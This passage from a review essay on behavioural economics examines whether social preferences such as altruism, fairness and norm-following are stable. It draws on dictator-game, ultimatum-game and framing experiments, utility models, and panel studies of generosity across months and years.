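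Students who saw the largest gifts gave more overall. They increased their giving when each point they gave up added many points for the other person and reduced it when it added few, so they were paying more attention to the total payoff and less to equality. Some students who had looked selfish in the first ten choices gave in the last ten as if they would trade their own points for the other person's whenever the exchange rate was good enough. Ten choices are not much evidence for assigning anyone a type, and a student near the border between two types can cross it by chance. Showing people the largest gifts is also a fairly strong hint that they should give more. Still, the estimated preferences changed even though the payoffs on offer hardly did.

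The source of the money has a narrower effect. Jakiela, in *Giving and Taking in the Lab*, varied the price of giving both when dictators divided their own earnings and when they divided money that others had earned. The source of the money changed the weight that dictators put on the other person's payoff relative to their own, but not how they responded to the price. In Andreoni and Miller's formula, $a$, the weight on one's own payoff, changed, while $k$, which governs the trade-off between equality and the total, did not. Cui and colleagues, however, found shifts in both, so $k$ also seems to depend on context. If so, researchers can't keep most of the standard model by measuring $k$ once and re-estimating only $a$ for each new context.

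People also differ in how much they care who earned the money. In *How Fair Shares Compare* (Jakiela 2014), villagers in western Kenya divided income that depended to varying degrees on effort. They generally gave other people the same weight whether or not those people had increased the total by their own work. More educated villagers, and people from villages closer to the road, did reward effort. *Social Preferences and Fairness Norms as Informal Institutions* compares a university laboratory with rural Kenya and likewise finds that the relative importance of earned and unearned status differs between the two. It would therefore be unwise to generalize from List's students to another country without checking whether people there also leave earned money alone.

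### Paying to avoid the question

Some people who share when they have to play the dictator game would rather not play it. Capraro and colleagues describe two experiments on this. Dana, Cain and Dawes found that some dictators would pay $1 to get out of the game. Lazear, Malmendier and Weber let people skip the game and still receive the most they could have earned by playing, and some who would otherwise have shared chose to skip it.

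The costly exit is harder to reconcile with outcome-based preferences than anything in List's experiment. Suppose a dictator has $10 and leaving costs $1. Leaving gives the dictator $9 and the other person nothing. Staying would let the dictator keep all $10 without making the other person worse off, or keep $9 and give the other person $1. Someone who leaves therefore gives up a dollar that either of them could have had. A selfish or spiteful person would stay and keep everything, and an altruist would stay and might give something. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, leaving is worth $9 - 9B$ and staying with everything is worth $10 - 10B$, which is larger for every $B$ below 1. One person's decision is enough for this argument, so it doesn't depend on whether two groups were alike.

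For the free exit, Lazear, Malmendier and Weber wrote down a utility function $u(D, x, y)$, where $x$ is the person's own payoff, $y$ is the other's, and $D$ is 1 if the person had the opportunity to share and 0 if not. With $e$ dollars to divide, they define a "reluctant sharer" by two conditions:

$$\max_{x}\, u(1, x, e-x) < u(0, e, 0), \qquad \arg\max_{x}\, u(1, x, e-x) < e.$$

The first condition means that the person prefers leaving with all the money to anything they can do in the game. The second means that, once in the game, they give some of it away. If we remove $D$, the two conditions contradict each other, because keeping $e$ would have to be both better than every gift and worse than some gift. Yet the experimenters found a significant number of people who meet both conditions, along with "willing sharers", who prefer to play and give, and "non-sharers", who keep everything either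 way.

People also avoid requests at home. In a door-to-door fundraising campaign by DellaVigna, List and Malmendier, which Capraro and colleagues also describe, households that found a flier on the doorknob a day before the solicitor came were less likely to open the door. When the flier had a box to tick to decline the visit, giving fell too, although the drop was significant only for small donations. It seems that many people who give small amounts do so to avoid saying no to someone's face, while larger donors mostly want to give.

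### Whether the giving is an artefact

Bardsley considered two explanations for the effect of a taking option. People may really value an option differently depending on what else they could do. Or giving in the dictator game may be an artefact, because subjects look for clues about what the experimenter expects of them. If the options run from giving nothing to giving everything, subjects may infer that the experiment is about giving. If they can also take, they have to reconsider what the experimenter expects. Bardsley thought the data favoured the artefact explanation.

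List similarly worries that the setup makes giving nothing look entirely selfish, because an authority figure hands a student money and then asks whether they would like to share it. When the student can also take money from the other person, giving nothing looks less bad, probably because people's sense of what is appropriate has shifted. List also notes that students who send cash to anonymous strangers in a laboratory very rarely do so anywhere else.

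One reply is that dictators understand the choice they are making. Capraro and colleagues cite an analysis by Brañas-Garza, Capraro and Rascón-Ramírez of more than 3,500 dictators, all of whom had correctly answered a question about which choice would earn them the most money. These dictators gave away 30.8% on average. In an early version of the analysis, *Gender differences in altruism* (2016), dictators recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, answered two comprehension questions, and anyone who got either one wrong was excluded.

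That is a good answer to anyone who thinks dictators give because they misunderstand the game, but a weak one to Bardsley, because a person can know that keeping everything pays best and still think the experimenter would like to see a gift. Repetition offers a better test, since people should worry less about the experimenter once the situation becomes familiar. Brosig-Koch, Riechmann and Weimann had the same people play the same dictator games three times, several weeks apart, and the players became more selfish. The experimenters attributed this partly to a fading wish to do what was expected. De Jong found the same increase in selfishness in a master's thesis that partly replicated the study.

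So some dictator giving is probably a response to the experimenter, but people respond to expectations outside the laboratory too. The people who did not open their doors to a fundraiser were at home, and they were reacting to what someone expected of them. List gives the example of an old lady crossing the street, whom chance has put next to us in a way that suggests we are responsible for her. "Artefact" is therefore a misleading word, because it suggests something that would vanish outside the laboratory. If expectations affect people in both settings, Bardsley's other explanation, that the value of an option depends on the set it belongs to, deserves at least as much credit as the one he preferred.

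### Changing only the words

List suspected that nearly everyone who could take $5 would take all of it, given full anonymity and the right wording. Other researchers have changed the wording but kept every option and payoff the same.

The best-known experiment of this kind is reported in *The Name of the Game* (Liberman, Samuels and Ross, 2004). Stanford undergraduates and Israeli fighter pilots played a prisoner's dilemma over several rounds. Half of each group played it as the "Wall Street Game" and half as the "Community Game", and players cooperated more in the "Community Game". The name affected players' choices far more than the people predicting those choices had expected, and predictions based on players' reputations did not distinguish cooperators from defectors.

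This result is weaker evidence against outcome-based preferences than its fame suggests. It fits Fehr and Schmidt's explanation that a friendly name makes players expect cooperation from each other. Ellingsen and co-authors have since proposed a similar model, in which the name affects players' beliefs about each other's altruism. Because the game has several rounds, each player also has more reason to care what the other expects. The result shows that a name can matter more than a person's reputation, but it can't show that the name changed what anyone wanted.

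Capraro and Vanzo ran six versions of a dictator game that differed only in the labels for the available actions. *Language-based game theory in the age of artificial intelligence* (Capraro, Di Paolo and colleagues, 2024) reports that people were less altruistic when the altruistic action was called "boost" than when it was called "donate". Expectations about another player's move can't explain this effect, because only one person makes a decision in a dictator game.

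In Capraro and Rand's trade-off game, one person chooses between two ways of paying themselves and two others. One option pays all three the same, and the other pays more in total but unequally. People leaned towards the equal option when it was labelled "more fair" and the other "less fair". They leaned towards the larger total when it was labelled "more generous" and the equal option "less generous". Capraro and colleagues note that the equal option is Pareto dominated, which means that the other option makes somebody richer and nobody poorer. Changing the labels was therefore enough to get some people to give up a gain that would have left nobody worse off.

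Responders in the ultimatum game react to wording as well. Eriksson and co-authors found that they turned down low offers more often when the instructions called this "rejecting the proposer's offer" than when they called it "reducing the proposer's payoff". The responder moves last, so the consequences of the choice do not depend on what anyone else will do. Inequity aversion and reciprocity would both predict the same response under either wording, because the money, the offer and the proposer's intentions are the same. Responders seem to have thought it less right to cut someone's pay than to refuse a bad deal, although both phrases describe the same act.

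The description of an act can matter even when nobody has chosen loaded words for it. In an experiment by Gneezy that Capraro and colleagues discuss, a sender knew which of two payoff splits was better for a receiver and sent a message about it. Many senders told the truth although a lie would have paid them more. People chose differently when they picked directly between the same two splits, where the selfish choice did not involve a lie.

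People can also exploit this sensitivity. When Capraro, Vanzo and Cabrales let recipients choose which instructions the dictator would read, a significant share picked wording that was likely to earn them more. Capraro, Di Paolo and colleagues report that Ścigała and co-authors found that calling a bribe a "cooperation act" could lead even people who scored high on honesty and humility to accept it.

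Not every change of wording affects how generous people are. In the "take" frame of the dictator game, the money starts with the recipient, or the two players share it, and the dictator decides how much to take. Unlike List's taking option, this frame adds no new outcomes. It only changes who holds the money at the start and what the move is called. Two studies, by Swope and co-authors and by Krupka and Weber, found that dictators were more generous in the take frame. Capraro and colleagues list four others that did not find this, by Eckel and Grossman, Dreber and co-authors, Halvorsen, and Hauge and co-authors. It would be useful to know in advance which changes of wording will affect people's choices.

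### Utility over descriptions

Capraro and colleagues conclude that economists should define utility over descriptions as well as payoffs. In the simplest version, an action with description $d$ gives player $i$ the utility

$$U_i = \pi_i + \lambda_i\, S(d),$$

where $S(d)$ is how good the description sounds and $\lambda_i$ is how much that matters to the player. Someone gives up 2 dollars to "donate" if the word is worth more than 2 dollars to them, and keeps the money if the same act has a name that is worth less.

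If a theorist can choose $S$ after seeing the results, the formula will fit any framing effect. It becomes a theory only if $S$ is determined by something other than the choices it has to explain.

Capraro, Di Paolo and colleagues tried to measure how positive each option in a dictator game sounds by using a language model. They collected 61 sets of instructions from 12 articles and gave them to GPT-4. For each set, the model estimated how positive an average person in the country would find keeping everything, giving half and giving everything, on a scale from 1 to 7. Keeping everything scored 2.6 on average, giving half 5.2 and giving everything 5.4. To calculate how much better generosity sounded than selfishness, the researchers subtracted the score for keeping everything from the score for giving half. Where giving everything scored higher than giving half, they subtracted it from the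 average of the two generous scores instead.

They estimated within each article how the rate of generous choices changed with this difference, then pooled the slopes. The pooled slope was 0.08 (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.13). If the rate runs from 0 to 1, one more point of sentiment goes with roughly 8 more people in every 100 choosing generously. Three variations on the prompt gave slopes of 0.08 or 0.09, though two of the intervals were wider.

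This is encouraging, but it does not isolate the effect of words. Some of the 61 conditions differed in more than language. One article compared real with hypothetical money, and another had separate conditions for a die roll, a quiz and seniority. Some of these articles may also have been in GPT-4's training data, in which case its scores would not be independent of the results. The scores also don't explain one of the clearest findings. In Capraro and Vanzo's experiment, people gave less under "boost" than under "donate", but GPT-4 gave both words the same ratings, 3.25 for keeping the money and 5.75 for giving it away.

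A model that includes only one's own money and the sentiment of words also makes predictions that look wrong. If giving half sounds at least as good as giving everything, the model implies that nobody should give everything, because that costs more and sounds no better. Yet Capraro, Di Paolo and colleagues themselves treat giving everything as one of the three common choices in the dictator game. The model also implies that people should not care how much the recipient gains from each token. But Andreoni and Miller's nearly utilitarian students passed on far more of their tokens when each one was worth more to the stranger, although the instructions were worded no more warmly. These students were responding to the other person's payoff, so a theory based on descriptions also needs a term for that payoff.

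Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass developed a much more general version, which Capraro and colleagues describe. It starts from a language, a collection of statements such as "Alice cooperates" or "Bob expects Alice to defect". A situation is a complete and consistent set of these statements, and each player assigns a utility to every situation. Ordinary game theory is the special case in which the statements are only about who plays what. The language can also be coarse. If someone thinks of prices only as "under $60" or "$60 and over", $59.99 feels different from $60 but the same as $59.98.

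The theory is so general that it may not predict much. Take a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets nothing. Suppose Alice hates living up to low expectations, so she loses 6 if she defects when Bob is sure she will. When Bob is sure, defecting gives her at most −1, so she cooperates. Otherwise she defects. This game has no Nash equilibrium, the usual solution, in which each player does the best they can with correct beliefs about the other. If Bob correctly expects Alice to defect, she wants to cooperate, and if he correctly expects her to cooperate or randomise, she wants to defect. Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass prove that a weaker solution, which keeps every strategy a player could reasonably defend, exists under a natural condition on the language, but in this game it rules out neither of Alice's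 actions.

*Human behaviour through a LENS* (2024) proposes, more narrowly, that language affects behaviour mainly by stirring emotions and suggesting which norms apply. It does not yet include a utility function to quantify these effects. Norms seem the more promising starting point, because researchers can ask people how appropriate each action is before anyone plays, then test whether the answers predict what other people do.

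## The view that motives are stable but context decides what they ask for

People can want the same thing and still act differently when the options or the wording change. Fehr and Charness argue that we can't tell whether a preference has changed until we specify what it is for. They illustrate this with an experiment by Sally Blount (1995), who compared an ultimatum game in which the proposer chose the offer with one in which a random device chose it. Responders were willing to accept less from the random device.

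A responder might reject 20 dollars out of 100 from a person but accept the same offer from the random device. Accepting leaves the responder 60 dollars behind in both games, so an economist who assumes inequity aversion must conclude that the preference is very unstable. An economist who assumes reciprocity, which is a willingness to pay to reward kind intentions and punish unkind ones, sees a stable preference, because the device has no intentions. If the responder had rejected both offers, the preference would have looked stable to the economist who assumes inequity aversion, and the one who assumes reciprocity would have been puzzled by the rejection of the device's offer.

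A claim that someone's motive is stable is therefore useful only if the motive is described precisely, because a vague description will fit anything the person does.

### Repaying kindness and unkindness

Martin Dufwenberg and Georg Kirchsteiger proposed one of the standard models of reciprocity in 2004. With two players, its core is

$$U_i = \pi_i + Y_i\, k_i\, \hat{k}_j.$$

Here $k_i$ is how kind player $i$ is to player $j$, $\hat{k}_j$ is how kind player $i$ thinks $j$ is to them, and $Y_i$ is how much reciprocity matters to player $i$. A player's kindness is the payoff they mean to give the other, minus the midpoint between the most and the least they could have given. Unkindness is therefore negative, and the product of two negative values is positive, so player $i$ gains utility from hurting a player they think has been unkind.

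Suppose a proposer with 100 dollars can offer either 50 or 20 and expects the responder to accept both. The midpoint is 35, so an offer of 20 is unkind by 15. Rejecting it costs the responder 20 dollars and the proposer 80. In the model, that revenge is worth $80 \times 15 \times Y$, or $1200Y$, to the responder, who therefore rejects if $Y$ is above 1/60. If a random device picks the 20, the proposer could not have given more or less, so their kindness is zero and the responder accepts for any value of $Y$. If the proposer chose the 20 when the only alternative was 10, the offer is kind by 5, and the responder again accepts. A responder with the same $Y$ can therefore reject an offer of 20 in one case and accept it in another.

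The drawback is that the model's predictions depend on beliefs that are hard to observe. If the responder thinks the proposer expected the offer of 20 to be rejected, the responder sees it as meant to leave them with nothing, and it is unkind by 25 instead of 15. Rejecting is then worthwhile for any $Y$ above 1/100. If $Y$ lies between 1/100 and 1/60, the theory allows both accepting and rejecting, depending on what the responder thinks the proposer expected.

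Reciprocity also can't fully explain people's concern for others' payoffs, because the recipient in a dictator game has done nothing for the dictator to repay. A different motive must explain why dictators give, and why they stop giving when they can also take.

### Caring how others do against a reference point

Breitmoser and Vorjohann (2022), in *Fairness-based Altruism*, propose that people care about others' well-being, and that a person's well-being depends on how their payoff compares with a reference point. They derived their formula for these preferences from axioms, or general assumptions about choice, rather than picking it to match the experiments.

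Four of the axioms concern choices within a single situation. The person can rank all the outcomes consistently. Tiny changes in payoffs don't overturn a clear preference. If two options give somebody the same payoff, the size of that payoff doesn't affect which option the person prefers. In at least some situations, multiplying everyone's payoffs by the same number leaves the ranking unchanged. If we also assume that only final payoffs matter, whatever the situation, we get essentially Andreoni and Miller's formula.

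Breitmoser and Vorjohann replace that last assumption with narrow bracketing, which means that people ignore money that everyone is sure to get anyway and judge only what the decision at hand adds. Two more technical axioms require that side payments can offset a change of context, with the payments for successive changes adding up, and that small changes of context have small effects. For a dictator, with payoff $\pi_1$, and a recipient, with payoff $\pi_2$, the utility function then becomes

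$$U = v(\pi_1 - r_1) + \alpha\, v(\pi_2 - r_2), \qquad v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{\beta} & \text{if } x \geq 0\\ -\delta(-x)^{\beta} & \text{if } x < 0.\end{cases}$$

The reference points are $r_1$ and $r_2$, $\alpha$ is the altruism weight, and $\delta$ is how much more heavily a shortfall weighs than an equal gain. When $\beta$ is between 0 and 1, the first dollar of a shortfall hurts more than the fifth. This is the value function of prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of choice under risk, applied to two people.

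Each player's reference point is the least they can end up with, plus a share $w_1$ of the money they have at stake and a smaller share $w_2$ of the money the other player has at stake. Adding an option to take money lowers the least the recipient can end up with, so it moves both players' reference points even if nobody uses it.

The formula can reproduce the reversal in List's experiment, where the dictator starts with $10 and the partner with $5. The table uses illustrative values of $\alpha = 0.22$, $\beta = 0.6$, $\delta = 2$, $w_1 = 0.5$ and $w_2 = 0.1$ throughout.

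| The dictator may | Dictator's reference point | Partner's reference point | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | $7.50 | $5.50 | Give 50 cents |
| Also take $1 | $7.60 | $5.00 | Leave the money alone |
| Also take up to $5 | $8.00 | $3.00 | Take all $5 |

In the first row, the partner needs another 50 cents to reach the reference point, and the dictator gives it. In the second, the partner has already reached it. No function of payoffs alone can describe someone who makes both choices. In the third row, the dictator could take $2 and still leave the partner at the reference point. But once the partner falls below that point, each further dollar taken does less harm than the last, so the dictator takes as much as the game allows. In List's experiment, most dictators who took money did take a lot.

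The same weights that lead this person to give and to take would also lead them to avoid the game. When asked to divide $10 with someone who has nothing, the dictator has reference points of $5 for themselves and $1 for the other person, and gives about $1. If the dictator can leave quietly with the $10, the other person never learns of the game and has a reference point of zero, so neither person falls short of their reference point. The dictator would therefore give up almost a dollar to leave.

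Breitmoser and Vorjohann tested the formula on nine published experiments with 981 people and about 6,500 decisions. They estimated the weights from one kind of game and used them to predict choices in other experiments. The formula predicted better than Andreoni and Miller's in all 12 comparisons, and significantly better in nine. A rival formula with the same number of parameters added a warm glow from giving and a "cold prickle" from taking. It fitted one of the original data sets best, but predicted worse than the simple formula in nine of the 12 comparisons. This is a good reason to distrust theories that have been tested only on the data used to build them.

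However, reference points reduced the overall prediction error only modestly, by just under 3% as measured by the log-likelihood. Breitmoser and Vorjohann then accounted for differences in the instructions, some of which refer neutrally to tokens to be divided, while others specify whose money it is. Adding one parameter for each set of predictions reduced the error by another 3.5%. The wording apparently shifts the reference points, and the axioms don't imply by how much.

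The axioms also leave out where the money came from, so the model can't explain why far fewer of List's dictators took money after everyone had worked for it. Breitmoser and Vorjohann say one could extend the model to cover this, but they have not done so.

### Following norms

A social norm can distinguish between earned and unearned money, or between giving and taking, without any change in the payoffs. Krupka and Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, assume that a person choosing action $a$ has the utility

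$$U(a) = V(\pi(a)) + \gamma N(a).$$

$V$ is the value of the person's own payoff. $N(a)$ is how socially appropriate people in general consider the action, from −1 to 1, and $\gamma$ is how much the person cares about appropriateness. The formula resembles the sentiment model of Capraro and colleagues, but it uses a shared judgement about the action instead of the tone of its description.

To measure $N$, Krupka and Weber described a game to people who would not play it and asked them to rate each action on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". A rater earned $5 or $10 extra if their rating of a randomly chosen action matched the most common one in the session. Raters therefore had a reason to report what they thought others would say instead of their own opinion. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015), in *Identifying social norms using coordination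 games*, found that dictators, recipients and uninvolved people gave similar ratings, so the method seems fairly robust to who does the rating.

Krupka and Weber showed each of 199 raters one of two dictator games with the same possible outcomes. In the standard game, the dictator starts with $10 and may give some away. In the "bully" game, each player starts with $5 and the dictator may give or take up to $5.

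| Final split (dictator, recipient) | Rating in the standard game | Rating in the bully game |
|---|---|---|
| $10, $0 | −0.80 | −0.90 |
| $9, $1 | −0.64 | −0.83 |
| $8, $2 | −0.44 | −0.67 |
| $7, $3 | −0.16 | −0.38 |
| $6, $4 | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| $5, $5 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

Raters judged unequal splits more harshly when the dictator had to take money to reach them, and the difference was largest for splits between sharing equally and keeping everything. Krupka and Weber therefore predicted that more people would choose the equal split in the bully game, and that more of those who didn't would take everything, because a small theft is nearly as inappropriate as a large one.

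They then had 106 other students play. Leaving out the few who gave away more than half, 17% chose the equal split in the standard game and 37% in the bully game. Among those who gave less than half, 40% kept everything in the standard game and 52% in the bully game. Both differences were statistically significant in their analysis, which adjusted for class size, but the second comes from groups of only 40 and 31 people, and chance alone could easily produce a 12-point gap between groups that small.

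These predictions may also help explain why studies disagree about whether the "take" frame makes people more generous. More equal splits raise the average gift, while more people taking everything lowers it, so the average can move either way.

Krupka and Weber used the choices and ratings together to estimate that people would give up $5.66 to take a "very appropriate" action instead of a "very inappropriate" one. For Lazear, Malmendier and Weber's experiment, in which people could skip the dictator game, their estimate was $5.68. Raters scored the appropriateness of leaving with $10 at −0.07 and of staying and keeping $10 at −0.80. If the full range from "very inappropriate" to "very appropriate" is worth $5.68, that difference is worth about $2, so many people who would share if they had to play have good reason to leave. The similarity of the two estimates is the best evidence in this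 section for a stable motive, since the experiments had different players and produced quite different behaviour.

### The reversal with a constant norm weight

A norm model can also produce List's reversal without any change in how much the dictator cares about norms. The table below uses invented ratings on a scale from −1 to 1 and gives the dictator only four options. Each cell shows the rating and then the utility, which is the dictator's payoff plus $2.50 times the rating.

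| Action | Dictator's payoff | Give only | May also take $1 | May also take $5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give $2.50 | $7.50 | 0.9 → **9.75** | 0.9 → 9.75 | 0.9 → 9.75 |
| Leave the money alone | $10 | −0.8 → 8.00 | 0.1 → **10.25** | 0.4 → 11.00 |
| Take $1 | $11 | not possible | −0.8 → 9.00 | −0.4 → 10.00 |
| Take $5 | $15 | not possible | not possible | −0.9 → **12.75** |

When the dictator can give but not take, giving nothing is the worst option. When taking is also possible, giving nothing counts as restraint, and its rating rises from −0.8 to 0.1. That increase is worth $2.25 to the dictator, which is enough to stop them from giving. When the dictator can take $5, the money outweighs even a very bad rating.

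Krupka and Weber also collected real ratings for List's experiment and compared his first group with the group who could take $1. People again chose more appropriate actions more often, other things equal, but the estimated price of appropriateness was only $2.67, three dollars less than in Krupka and Weber's own experiment. Krupka and Weber compared the weight on money and the weight on norms separately across the two experiments and found no significant difference. But the standard errors of the two prices are 49 and 98 cents, so the three-dollar gap is hard to attribute to chance. The willingness to pay for appropriateness may be less constant than they suggest.

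### People who follow rules for no reason

If the norm weight is a stable trait, it should show up in situations that have nothing to do with sharing. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2015), in *Norms Make Preferences Social*, had people walk a stick figure across a screen past five red traffic lights. Each light turned green five seconds after the figure reached it, but people could walk on at any time. They started with €8 and lost 8 cents a second, so waiting at every light cost them €2. The instructions included a rule to wait for green but gave no reason for it.

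Waiting at the lights benefited nobody, so someone who cares only about payoffs, their own or other people's, would walk straight through. Yet 62.5% of people waited at every light when the instructions mentioned a rule. Only 12.5% did when the instructions described the lights without mentioning a rule.

Kimbrough and Vostroknutov then had people play ten rounds of a public goods game in groups of four. Without telling the players, they grouped the rule-followers, who had waited longest, with each other, and the rule-breakers, who had waited least, with each other. Both kinds of group began by contributing 58% of their money. By the last round, the rule-followers were contributing 64% and the rule-breakers 29%. In randomly formed groups, contributions fell from about 60% to just over 40%, and people who had waited longer did not contribute more than others.

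This pattern makes sense if the norm is to contribute as long as others do, because a rule-follower in a group of rule-breakers then has no obligation to continue. It fits less well with the idea that the traffic lights simply identified altruists, who should have given more whatever group they were in. Rule-followers also seemed to respond more to others' contributions, but this more direct evidence was only marginally significant.

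The other games gave weaker support. Waiting time had a correlation of just 0.19 with giving in the dictator game, and almost no correlation with offers or rejections in the ultimatum game. The seven responders who had waited longest demanded at least €5 out of €16 on average, and the seven who had waited least demanded at least €2, but such small groups from the extremes are weak evidence. A later version of the task, in which the rule was to put virtual balls into the less profitable of two buckets, had a correlation of 0.41 with dictator giving, so the traffic-light task may just have been a noisy measure.

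People who wait at an imaginary traffic light may only be doing what they think the experimenter wants. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov accept this and argue that caring what an experimenter wants is a case of caring about norms. Bardsley's worry about the dictator game would then support their theory. But it also means the task measures obedience to a rule that someone in authority has just stated, which may differ from following an unstated norm among equals.

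### Whether the view forbids anything

Critics can object that a theorist who chooses the motive after seeing the behaviour can make any change in it fit a stable motive. Krupka and Weber's formula has the same weakness as the sentiment model because, for any action, some set of ratings makes that action the best one if the norm weight is large enough.

Its defenders answer that they measure the ratings separately, from people who don't make the choices. This is a good answer, because the formula's predictions can then be tested and found wrong. For instance, it predicts that nobody will choose an action if another one both pays them more and is rated more appropriate. But nine of Krupka and Weber's 106 dictators gave away more than half the money, even though an equal split would have paid them more and was rated more appropriate.

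The formula also limits how much norms can affect choices. In List's experiment, taking $5 instead of leaving the money alone can at most move a dictator from the top of the rating scale to the bottom. If money counts in proportion to its amount, anyone who would pay less than $5 to avoid that drop takes the money, whatever the ratings are. But after people had worked for their money, 66% of List's dictators left it alone. That is possible if the typical dictator would pay $5.66 to avoid the full drop, but hard to reconcile with the $2.67 estimated from List's other groups.

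Larger stakes are a bigger problem for a fixed price of appropriateness. In the standard game with $10, the equal split is rated 1.67 points above keeping everything. At the estimated price, that difference is worth about $4.70, which nearly makes up for the $5 the split costs. With $100 to divide, the equal split would cost $50, and a norm worth $4.70 would stop almost nobody from keeping it all. Yet Breitmoser and Vorjohann cite reviews of many experiments, which found that stake size makes little difference to how people share. Krupka and Weber could assume that an extra dollar is worth less to people as the sums grow, but then the price of appropriateness would no longer be a fixed amount that carries over from one game to the next.

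Even when norms are measured separately from behavior, the theory does not always predict what people do. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov asked 205 people to rate how appropriate each action was in their games, including a trust game. In that game, one player sends money, the experimenter triples it, and the other player decides how much to return. Raters thought it most appropriate to return everything, but almost no one returned more than half. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov also collected the ratings after they had seen how people played, and they concede that no theory can yet identify the norm in a new situation in advance. This limitation would also matter to anyone designing AI agents to follow norms.

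Even successful predictions may not show which motive is stable. Breitmoser and Vorjohann use their own model to measure each player's well-being, and report that Krupka and Weber's ratings closely track the well-being of whichever player is worse off. A dictator who chooses highly rated actions could therefore care about norms or about the other person. People waited at the traffic lights when no one else stood to gain, which helps separate the two motives but shows only that some people follow some rules for the rules' own sake.

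### Norms and weights in other domains

Most of this evidence concerns small sums of money. In *Social norms and preferences for generosity are domain dependent*, Erkut ran a series of experiments in which people divided either money or time spent listening to an unpleasant high-pitched sound. They tended to split the listening time equally but keep most of the money. The norms for dividing the two also differed, in a way that could explain the difference in generosity. This is good evidence for the view that motives are stable, since the same concern for norms would lead people to divide the listening time more equally than the money.

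Other studies are harder to reconcile with a single norm weight for each person. *Individuals of high socioeconomic status are altruistic in sharing money but egoistic* reports a survey in which 7,772 people in Germany, Poland, Sweden and the United States divided money and time between themselves and someone else. People of higher status gave away more money and less time than others did. If everyone faced the same norms of sharing, those who cared more about norms should have been more generous with both.

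One possible explanation is that the norms themselves depend on status, so that people expect the rich to share money but not time. Another is that people of higher status care more about norms when money is at stake than when time is. Archambault, Kalenscher and De Laat (2019) found that sharing among Maasai herders in Kenya similarly depended on the resource, on how close the herders were to the recipient, and on the combination of the two. To tell whether the norms differ or people care about them to different degrees, researchers would have to measure the norms separately for each group, resource and relationship. Krupka, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *When in Rome*, did part of this by asking people born in the United States and elsewhere to rate tipping and lateness, and varying whose ratings they had to match.

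## Whether the same person shows the same concern over time, across tasks and outside the laboratory

If each person puts a fixed weight on other people's payoffs, someone who is more generous than their neighbour in March should still be more generous in June, in a different game, and when a colleague needs help. Researchers check this by testing the same people more than once. The answer depends on whether they look at rank, which is how generous a person is compared with others, or level, which is how much the person gives up. If everybody gave half as much as before, every rank would stay the same and every level would fall. A fixed weight implies that both are stable.

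### Months and years

Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, tested students in Zurich in February 2010 and again in May. Each time, the students made 117 choices between two ways of dividing money between themselves and another person. In 78 of these choices, the other person had first treated them kindly or unkindly. The researchers estimated how much weight each student put on the other's payoff when the student had more than the other person and when the student had less, and how much kind or unkind treatment changed that weight. Fehr and Charness report that the correlation between the two dates was 0.48 for one of the two basic weights and 0.56 for the other. They give the sample as 196 students, but Bruhin and colleagues report that only 174 came back and that they excluded 14 of those because their choices were too erratic.

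Bruhin and colleagues also sorted the students into types, using a statistical method that doesn't need the types to be defined beforehand. About half were moderate altruists, who would pay 15 cents to give a dollar to someone with less than themselves. Somewhat under 40% were strong altruists, who would pay 86 cents. The remaining tenth did little for people with less, but would pay 78 cents to take a dollar from someone with more. In May, 76% of the students were the same type as in February, compared with about 42% if they had switched types at random.

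The average weight students put on the other's payoff hardly changed either. Between February and May, it went from 0.26 to 0.25 for students who were ahead and from 0.08 to 0.10 for students who were behind. Only the extra weight they gave to someone who had been kind fell significantly.

Fehr, Epper and Senn (2023), in *The Fundamental Properties, Stability and Predictive Power of Distributional Preferences*, followed a broad sample of Swiss adults from 2017 to 2020. Participants chose from sets of seven options, some of which let them pay to make the other person poorer. Fehr and Charness give the results for 415 people who faced the same sets both times. About 55% of their choices were identical. The rank correlations, which compare only how people are ordered, were 0.458 and 0.428 for the two weights. 68% of people stayed in the same type (inequality averse, altruistic or predominantly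 selfish).

Among people who were inequality averse or altruistic in 2017, 89% were again one or the other in 2020, only slightly above the rate of about 84% in the whole panel that year. Among the selfish, 60% were still selfish in 2020, far above the panel rate of about 16%. Of every 100 people in the panel, about 10 were selfish in 2017. Six of them were still selfish in 2020, and 10 of the other 90 had become selfish. So someone who looked selfish in 2017 was more than five times as likely as anyone else to look selfish three years later, but most of the people who looked selfish in 2020 had not looked selfish in 2017.

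In the German Internet Panel, 2,583 people took Kerschbamer's test in both 2016 and 2018, and 60% stayed in the same one of four types. Answers to survey questions are less stable than choices in these games. Fehr and Charness cite a study by Chuang and Schechter in which people's answers about punishing unkindness in 2007 and 2010 correlated at only 0.21 to 0.32.

### What a correlation of one half means

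If people's generosity scores follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5 between two dates, the more generous of two randomly chosen people on the first date will also be the more generous on the second in two cases out of three, compared with one in two by chance.

But the scores contain noise, because people get tired, misread a question, or are nearly indifferent between two options. Suppose a score is the person's real concern plus a random error, and call the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people the reliability, $R$. If the errors on the two dates are unrelated, then

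$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{real}} \times \sqrt{R_1 R_2},$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the reliabilities of the two measurements. With a reliability of 0.7 on both dates, an observed correlation of 0.5 implies a real one of 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. The more generous person then really is more generous again in three cases out of four. With a reliability of 0.9, the real correlation is only 0.56, and with 0.5 it is a perfect 1.

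The same result is therefore compatible with moderate stability and with no change in rank. There is some evidence that the reliability is well below 0.9. Bruhin and colleagues found that a student's own estimated weights predicted their choices in other games no better than the average weights of their type did, which suggests that many of the differences between students of the same type are noise. But the formula assumes that errors don't repeat. A person who misunderstands the task in the same way both times looks more consistent than their concern for others is.

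Correcting for noise is right when asking whether people have a lasting disposition, but predicting what a particular person will do next from one test requires the uncorrected figure.

### When the level changes

A correlation can't show whether everybody has become less generous. Brosig-Koch, Riechmann and Weimann found in *The dynamics of behavior in modified dictator games* that repeat players gave less over time. Both players started each game with 500 points, and in four games the dictator could take up to all of the other player's points. The 35 students who came to every session took 302 points on average the first time, 425 four weeks later, and 496 four weeks after that. Only students who were selfish from the start kept making the same choices.

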